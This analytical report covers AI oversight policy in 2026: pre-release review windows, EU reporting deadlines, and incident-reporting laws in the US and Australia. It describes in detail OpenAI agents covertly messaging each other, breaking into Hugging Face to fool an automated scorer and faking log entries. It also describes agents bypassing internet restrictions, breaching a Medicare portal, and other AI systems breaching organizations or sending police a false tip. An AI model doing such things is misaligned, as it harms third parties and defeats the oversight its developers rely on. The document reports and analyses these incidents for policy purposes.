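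Accounts differ on whether this was voluntary. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step, taken as the strongest path to wide availability, and wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a de facto preapproval regime and cites both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. These accounts are compatible, because a company can freely choose to cooperate after seeing what happened to a competitor. Because OpenAI agreed, the consequences of refusing remain unknown.

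OpenAI's release plan was relevant to the government's decision, because officials would have had no reason to ask for a limited preview if the company had planned one from the start.

### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days from warning to rollout

On 7 August, three days after the White House briefing on the framework, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still under development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model with Critical capability can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would work with government agencies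 and AI safety organizations to test the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then gave Astra the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that result might partly reflect flaws it had seen in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI still judged the safeguards good enough for release and began the rollout on 3 September.

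| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber rating | High | Critical |
| First public notice | 26 June (limited preview) | 7 August ("cannot rule out" Critical) |
| What officials saw | Release plans and capabilities, before 26 June | Not public; the US government was among the first testers with full cyber access |
| What officials asked for | A limited preview | Nothing that OpenAI disclosed |
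| Wider release | 9 July | From 3 September |

Officials who acted on the August warning had 27 days before the rollout, close to the full 30-day window, while those who waited for the Critical rating had two. The preliminary warning was therefore much more useful to them than the final rating, even though it was less certain.

Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that the small group with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. It also reported that the launch was some weeks late because OpenAI had paused its work after the Hugging Face breach in July, so the delay seems to have been the company's own choice. OpenAI reported no government test results or requests from officials in either announcement.

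This silence is weaker evidence than it would have been in June. The order requires the framework to include nondisclosure terms, and a company bound by them might not be allowed to announce a request. Publication dates are also a poor guide to what officials knew. The UK's AI Security Institute published its findings on Astra on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began, but it may have shared them with OpenAI and the US government much earlier. In August, OpenAI promised government testing without naming the agencies or dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the British results could have affected the launch.

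The visible restriction fell on the model with the lower rating, probably because the two release plans differed. OpenAI intended to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but it planned from the start to give Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first, which is roughly what officials had asked for in June. Private requests could also explain the restriction.

### The European deadline is the day of release

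The comparable document in the EU is the Model Report required by the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The report describes what the model can do, which systemic risks the developer found and how it reduced them. Signatories must give it to the AI Office by the time they put the model on the market. The full report can follow up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report on time. For a model that went on sale in the EU on 3 September 2026, the extended deadline would have been 24 September.

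The AI Office learns earlier, from the compute notice, that a large model is coming, but it receives the evidence about the model's dangers late.

American officials can see a model weeks before its release but have no clear authority to stop it. European officials have that authority, but they may not see the developer's risk assessment until the day the model goes on sale. The European arrangement works tolerably when a model can be recalled, which isn't possible once its weights are public.

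### What officials can do in 30 days

Thirty days is enough to run tests that already exist, because the bottleneck is computing power and testers can add more of it. Before GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chip running automated attacks against its safeguards. To match that in 30 days, a government would need about 970 A100s running continuously. That is feasible, though the government might have to borrow the chips from the developer it was checking.

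New tests are harder to fit into the 30-day window. To measure how long people take on the longest tasks that models can now do, testers have to pay someone to do them. METR's highest estimate of task length for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks for one person, so any such test would have to be ready before the window opened. Benchmarks also become too easy, as ExploitBench did for Astra. If the classified benchmark does too, the threshold will cover every new flagship model and no longer help officials decide which ones need attention.

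The model that officials test may also differ from the one that customers get. The order lets developers ask about models "under development", and training can continue during the review. UK AISI had already found that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the first on the same simulated attack. An earlier review leaves more time to act on the result but makes the result more likely to be out of date at launch.

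Safeguards also make a release harder to judge. In OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without safeguards, Astra is more capable at hacking than Sol, but customers might still find it harder to misuse. The order's benchmark measures only capability, so officials would also need the finished product to judge the release. Even then, they could miss weaknesses, as the bypass of Fable 5's well-tested safeguards showed.

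If the result is bad, officials could ask for a delay or a smaller group of first users, as they did with GPT-5.6. They could also warn banks and software makers, as in April, and send any flaws the model had found to the clearinghouse that another part of the order created to coordinate fixes. That would help, though 30 days is short for repairs on the scale that Mythos Preview made necessary. If the developer refused to wait, officials could use export controls again, on the same doubtful legal basis as in June.

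A developer could not know beforehand which results would lead to which of these responses. If a company got a bad result on day 25 of the 30-day window, it would have five days to find out what the government wanted, and the government would have to decide within the same five days.

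## The Hugging Face breach: evidence of agents acting without authorization

The American review window covers models that a developer is about to release. The best-known AI incident of 2026 came mostly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so even a perfect review would have missed it. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks without supervision) broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

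The breach gave governments unusually detailed evidence of misaligned behavior, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend or authorize. American officials responded with a voluntary accord, new task forces and demands for documents. As far as is publicly known, only the companies have decided to stop training or hold back a model because of such behavior.

### How the breach became known

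Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production systems over a weekend and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind it.

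OpenAI did not know either. A security alert on 19 July led its staff to unusual activity in their own systems, and by the next day they had connected it to Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. A law requiring OpenAI to report the incident as soon as it knew would have produced no report until four days after Hugging Face published its own account.

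Signs had appeared much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message that one agent left for others on a shared internal service to 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages, along with forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the service, and security staff unintentionally erased the messages when they rebuilt it. The people leading the repair didn't understand what the messages meant. OpenAI then resumed its hacking evaluations, and the agents soon had a new message board.

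A report to the government in late May would have come about six weeks before the attack, in time for officials to ask for tighter isolation of the agents. As far as the public record shows, nobody outside OpenAI received one. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several such warnings, so it would have had to recognize their importance before it could report them.

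### What the agents wanted

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and three outside investigators published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two of the investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, with its usual safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of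 the unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

In its first statement, OpenAI said the models had been trying to get the test answers. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that many agents already had the answers through a shortcut, and believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

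ExploitGym's creators also estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken in the intended way. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents often recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help other agents. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase, more than 90% quickly took part. Some refused, and a few interfered to stop the transfer of private data.

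The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions with them in advance. The questions did not cover the earlier incidents in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. There was too much material to read by hand, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyze most of it. They acknowledge that they could not rule out that Sol, which had taken part in the attack, deceived them.

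Other companies had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

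### What officials did, up to December

| Date (2026) | Official step | Did the breach cause it? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public on 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | No, it reportedly began earlier | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic must answer the October demands |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley's probe | Yes | Not by itself |
| 25 September | US–China channel for AI incidents | Possibly in part | No developer |
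| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Probably in part | No, it is voluntary |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton | Probably in part | No penalty is public |
| 5 November | Justice Department task force | Little sign of it | Prosecutors, loosely |

The FTC inquiry has the most legal force but the weakest causal link to the breach. It began before OpenAI's disclosure, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). It also covers METR, one of the organizations that investigated the breach, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

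CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sent both companies civil subpoenas in mid-October. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes demands of more than 50 pages each, covering past incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The breach may well have influenced those questions. So far the FTC has compelled the companies to provide information but has not required them to change how they train or test models. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in security tests that lead to hacks. Such liability could eventually matter more than the subpoenas.

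Hawley's probe is the only step on the list that was clearly a response to the breach, as the title of Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests. A senator's questions have no legal force unless a committee backs them with a subpoena.

The US–China channel came out of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A summer of AI incidents presumably made the idea more attractive, but was probably not the only cause. The channel connects the two governments and creates no duties for developers.

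Trump signed the Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Officials and companies set deadlines for these commitments at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

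The phrase about unexpected access is the clearest sign that the year's breaches affected the Accord, though it describes Anthropic's incidents just as well. The government has not announced any consequence for missing a deadline.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. By 16 October the group had begun work on a 120-day clock, ending around mid-February. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". As a result, federal officials now ask about misaligned behavior directly. In late November, Jonathan Tam of the law firm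 Baker McKenzie still described the federal approach as largely voluntary. Bipartisan bills in Congress would require incident reports and independent audits, and create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law.

The Justice Department's task force mostly targets misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, according to the founding memo quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A test that led to an unintended break-in does not fit that list well. The European Commission has asked about developers' security practices.

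### What the companies stopped

OpenAI took the research model offline and encrypted it. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. It also introduced stricter monitoring. If a severe alert goes off and the staff on duty cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The official steps include no such predefined response.

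The controls soon failed. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

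OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed that OpenAI had dropped the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. The model would presumably have gone on sale in October if it had done better on this measure of misaligned behavior. No public account describes government officials as having a role in the decision.

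Anthropic also suspended outside hacking evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In mid-September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

The companies saw the evidence first, understood it best and needed no legal authority to stop their own computers. They may also have been trying to forestall regulation, so the pauses don't prove that companies would do the same if the government had no interest in the subject. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how complete its pauses were.

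### Earlier predictions and the argument over warning shots

In August 2024 Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, wrote in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* that he doubted even clear evidence of an escape attempt would be enough to persuade them. He imagined a company whose models already did most of its research. He expected some people there to dismiss the attempt as a quirk of training and to argue that the models were too valuable to switch off while competitors carried on.

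OpenAI did more than this suggests, but its choice in July was easier than the one he described. The research model brought in no revenue, and shutting it down did not stop the company's research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, stayed on sale. Eight days after the August reports, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against his prediction, because OpenAI gave up a commercial release that was weeks away, though it could still sell GPT-6 Astra.

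Observers disagree about how much the breach affected governments. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in late July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach implied. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that it raised international concern but has still not received the attention it deserves. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* starts instead from the impression that AI policy was shifting, and asks why this incident had an effect when little about it was new.

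In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi relays a reporter's notes from Sam Altman's visit to Congress. Asked whether Hugging Face had come up, Altman said "not really", but he said he was open to mandatory testing before release. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last one.

Judging by the dates, officials seem to have responded slowly to the breach. Bessent and Powell met the banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Commerce restricted Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's call. But the first public step that clearly responded to the Hugging Face attack, Hawley's probe, came about seven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Private contacts may have come much sooner. By the time Trump signed the Accord, Anthropic had disclosed its own breaches, OpenAI's agents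 had probed government websites, and several AI executives had called for a slower pace.

Officials responded slowly partly because there was little left to stop. By the time they learned whose agents were responsible, the attack was over and Hugging Face had closed the security holes that let the agents in. With Mythos Preview and Fable 5, officials could act the same day, by warning banks or taking a model off the market. The Hugging Face breach is mostly relevant to rules for future tests and models, and those rules take months to write.

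Officials also had a plausible reason to wait, because the evidence supports more than one conclusion.

### A faulty test or misaligned aims

The case for blaming the test is strong. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, removed safeguards and didn't monitor their reasoning during these evaluations. It estimates that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. When OpenAI repeated such tests with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more. At a hundredth of the July rate, about seven agents would have joined the attack, perhaps too few to organize it. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

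But the instructions clearly specified the allowed method, and some agents refused to join, so a model in that position could behave differently. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during earlier training, which makes it hard to blame ExploitGym alone. OpenAI lists misalignment and missing safeguards as separate causes.

Hugging Face lost some internal data and had to rebuild systems, but it found no damage to the files its users rely on. The agents did, however, gain full control of at least one of its servers. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July, six days after the end of the period METR and Redwood examined. The damage was small partly because causing more would not have helped the agents cheat. Agents with the same access and a different goal could have done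 far more harm.

In the first section's example, a report of such an attack could be as little use to the government as the weak test if 60% of dangerous models, and 40% of models that are safe in ordinary use, would attack outsiders during a badly designed test. Perhaps only 5% of safe models would do so if the tasks were solvable and normal safeguards were on. A report of an attack under those conditions would raise the probability of danger from 5% to 39%, enough to justify a delay.

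### What clearer evidence would look like

The most informative cases would therefore be those in which a model exceeded its authority even though it had an easy, permitted way to finish its task. It would also matter whom the model was trying to deceive. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries, mostly small experiments, in about 7% of the agent records they examined, and the reasoning they saw behind these entries was always about the automated scorer. If an agent altered its records to mislead its human supervisors, a bad test would be a much less plausible explanation.

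Another useful sign is whether the behavior returns after the developer has tried to remove it. OpenAI said in August that it was teaching its next models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorized instructions. If GPT-6.1 Astra had that training and still strayed outside its scope, its test results would be stronger evidence than the breach. OpenAI has not published those results, so officials elsewhere can't judge whether the failures were dangerous or just annoying.

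METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones to find out what drove the model's behavior and how training led to it. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. The August investigation did not address the three questions whose answers would help officials most: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The auditors that the companies agreed to hire by 31 December could investigate these questions, provided they can choose which records to examine and can rerun the tests with solvable tasks.

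## The Australian Medicare portal breach and incident reporting deadlines

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later. Ministers have since promised to require rapid incident reporting, with a regulator to enforce it, but have not yet introduced a bill. California already had a reporting law in June, but it almost certainly did not cover the breach, and no AI law anywhere required OpenAI to tell Australia.

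### Where the 84 days went

The agent was researching government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. There it found it could run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data it reached was aggregated and has since become public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

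On 23 November, the government tabled in Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the delays.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs | Up to 54 days |
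| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | At least 29 days |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | About 36 hours |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and takes the portal offline | 4 days |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 4 days |

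The usual figure of 84 days counts from 18 June, the US date of the breach, to the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days if both dates are in the same time zone. OpenAI's records first show that it knew anything about two-thirds of the way through that period.

OpenAI could have told a minister sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles on 1 September and did not mention the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Nine days later, OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day, and it attracted hoaxes, as minister Katy Gallagher conceded in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email opened by reporting a "security vulnerability" in the portal, so it looked like a helpful tip about Australia's software, although OpenAI's own model had already exploited the flaw.

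Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, said in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* (2026) that such notices should be timely, complete and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's was not.

The email led Services Australia to take the portal offline within a day of confirming the flaw, which it evidently hadn't known about. A notice on 12 August could have prompted the agency to close the hole about four weeks earlier.

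Officials then rated the incident "low" in impact, which was reasonable for a leak of aggregate statistics but did not reflect what the episode revealed about OpenAI's agents. The AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only after a member of Gallagher's staff pointed out that people would ask when the institute had been told. A briefing for the minister on 18 September stated that the breach had no regulatory implications, but the government announced a new regulator less than two months later.

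### What Australia has decided

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach while in New York for the UN General Assembly. He called it "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). His department led a rapid review with the security agencies and the AI Safety Institute. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company should have informed those affected much earlier. On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice.

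On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but did not publish its findings. Many of the recommendations commit it only to considering or exploring a measure. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behavior, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties, including an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that none of this creates a new duty.

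Ministers went further in a separate announcement the same day. They will propose six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia:

1. Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage serious risks.
3. Allow independent evaluation of their models.
4. Notify the government of incidents rapidly.
5. Publish safety and security frameworks.
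6. Respond to updated standards.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the points still undecided, including the definitions of a frontier AI company and an incident, the meaning of "rapidly" and the size of the penalties. Albanese told reporters that the legislation would reach Parliament in 2027.

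The clearest order already in effect applies to the government itself. The Home Affairs department has told agencies to review their systems by March 2027 for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

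### The breach or the late notice

Much of this would have happened without the breach. The government set up an Office of AI in July to oversee national AI standards, two months before it heard from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) describes the breach as reinforcing an existing effort. News reports such as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) present the regulator as a response to the breach. The breach explains the regulator's timing, but probably not the whole idea.

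OpenAI's late notice seems to have done more than the breach itself to put incident reporting at the centre of the plan. Albanese called the direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. If OpenAI had phoned a minister on 13 August, the government would have had a patched website, no stolen personal data and little reason to review how companies report incidents. The companies also made a reporting duty easy to propose. Reporting is currently voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament they would welcome a legal requirement, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

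The breach itself explains the possible criminal offence and the check of government systems better than the late email does. Neither would have prevented a late email, and both would still make sense if OpenAI had emailed on the first day.

### Three laws and one set of dates

**California.** SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
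2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office can pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it can't order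 a developer to do anything about its model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report.

The Medicare breach fits none of the four events. Nobody was hurt, the weights were not involved, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent got around the portal's restrictions, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final version follows California's definition closely. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report. According to the governor's office, that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal investigation could delay the deadline. Reports will go to a new state office called DIGIT, which oversees the large developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation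 and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers (2026).

The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a broader definition, which included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have had to think hard about whether the Medicare breach met that definition. The breach almost certainly does not meet the definition in the final text.

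**The European Union.** Under the AI Act, a serious incident leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines that start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The AI Office can demand information and require changes, and the Commission can restrict or recall a model.

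The five-day deadline was written for events like a break-in to a government server. But the case for reporting this one would have been weak, because Services Australia rated its impact as low, it happened outside Europe, and the Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

The table assumes that the breach had qualified, that each rule had been in force, and that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August.

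| Rule | Deadline | Latest date for the report | Days before the actual notice | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | DIGIT |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | 17 August | 24 | AI Office |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | 14 | Office of Emergency Services |

Even the strictest deadline would have saved only 26 of the 84 days. The report would also have gone to officials in Albany, Brussels or Sacramento, who had no control over the portal. California's Office could have forwarded it to Washington, and Washington to Canberra, but SB 53 does not require either step. A deadline therefore needs an accompanying rule requiring notice to whoever can fix the affected system. Australia's proposal would solve this for Australia, though perhaps not for a victim in a country without such a law.

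### No public filings from California

California has not published how many reports it received in 2026, and no action on any of them is publicly known. The law exempts the reports from public records requests but requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized, aggregated information every year from January 2027. A summary showing few or no filings would be hard to interpret, because even in a year when agents broke into several organizations, the incidents could fall outside the narrow definition or a developer could fail to report them.

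In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and his twelve co-authors say California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information, and recommend that the state make sure it receives enough about serious incidents. The simplest way would be to drop the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. The Office would then need a way to handle many more minor reports.

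### Near misses and counts without a denominator

The agent's failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare was a near miss. It caused no harm, but an official who knew about it on 19 June could have warned other agencies that an agent was probing health statistics sites. OpenAI later disclosed other minor cases in Australia. In one, agents found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and survey statistics.

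The government sometimes relies on journalists for this kind of information. In August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked classes at an Australian gym beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a warning the next day, citing the report. The consequences were minor, but the assistant had achieved its user's goal in a way the user had not approved, as the Medicare agent had two months earlier.

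Collecting more of these reports would not by itself show whether agents are becoming more dangerous. The number of reports is the product of four quantities:

reports = runs × incident rate × share detected × share reported

Suppose a developer carries out 1 billion runs in a quarter, one in 50 million goes wrong, and the developer detects 20% of those incidents and reports them all. That makes 20 incidents and 4 reports. In the next quarter, it carries out 2 billion runs, one in 100 million goes wrong, and better monitoring detects 60% of the incidents. That again makes 20 incidents, but 12 reports. The number of reports has tripled, even though each run is half as likely to go wrong.

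OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered billions of runs, but it has not published how many of those runs it examined closely or how many incidents it found. An official who receives a thirteenth report therefore can't tell whether to worry more or less. A reporting form could ask for the number of runs and how the developer monitored them, which would take developers little effort and make the incident counts much more useful.

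### Protection for those who report

A company that reports an incident gives its regulator evidence against itself. Let F be the penalty for the incident, G the extra penalty for hiding it, and q the probability that someone else finds out. A company that only wants to minimize its expected penalty will report if F is less than q × (F + G). If q is 10%, G has to be more than nine times F. If the law also halves F for companies that report, G only has to be more than four times F. A q of 10% may be too high for intrusions of this kind, since Services Australia had apparently not noticed the breach for nearly three months.

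This is the argument for what Australian law calls limited-use protection, which restricts how the government can use information that companies share about cyber incidents. The parliamentary committee's final report would extend it to information that AI developers must give certain authorities. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Ministers accepted the recommendation to explore this protection but did not mention it when they announced the six duties.

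Limited-use protection is in tension with the proposed criminal offence, because a developer's lawyers will hesitate over a candid report if it could start a prosecution, even one based on other evidence. The offence would also give companies a reason to find and prevent incidents, so the government may want both. It would then have to specify which facts prosecutors can use. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that fines are enough for companies this wealthy. His doubt is reasonable in New York, where the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the law to apply.

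Employees need protection too, since they may be the only ones who know about an incident their company has decided not to report. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who handle critical safety risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The UK has no comparable law for AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists whistleblower protection among ten gaps in British rules, along with mandatory incident reporting and the power to stop a model.

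### Late for one harm, early for another

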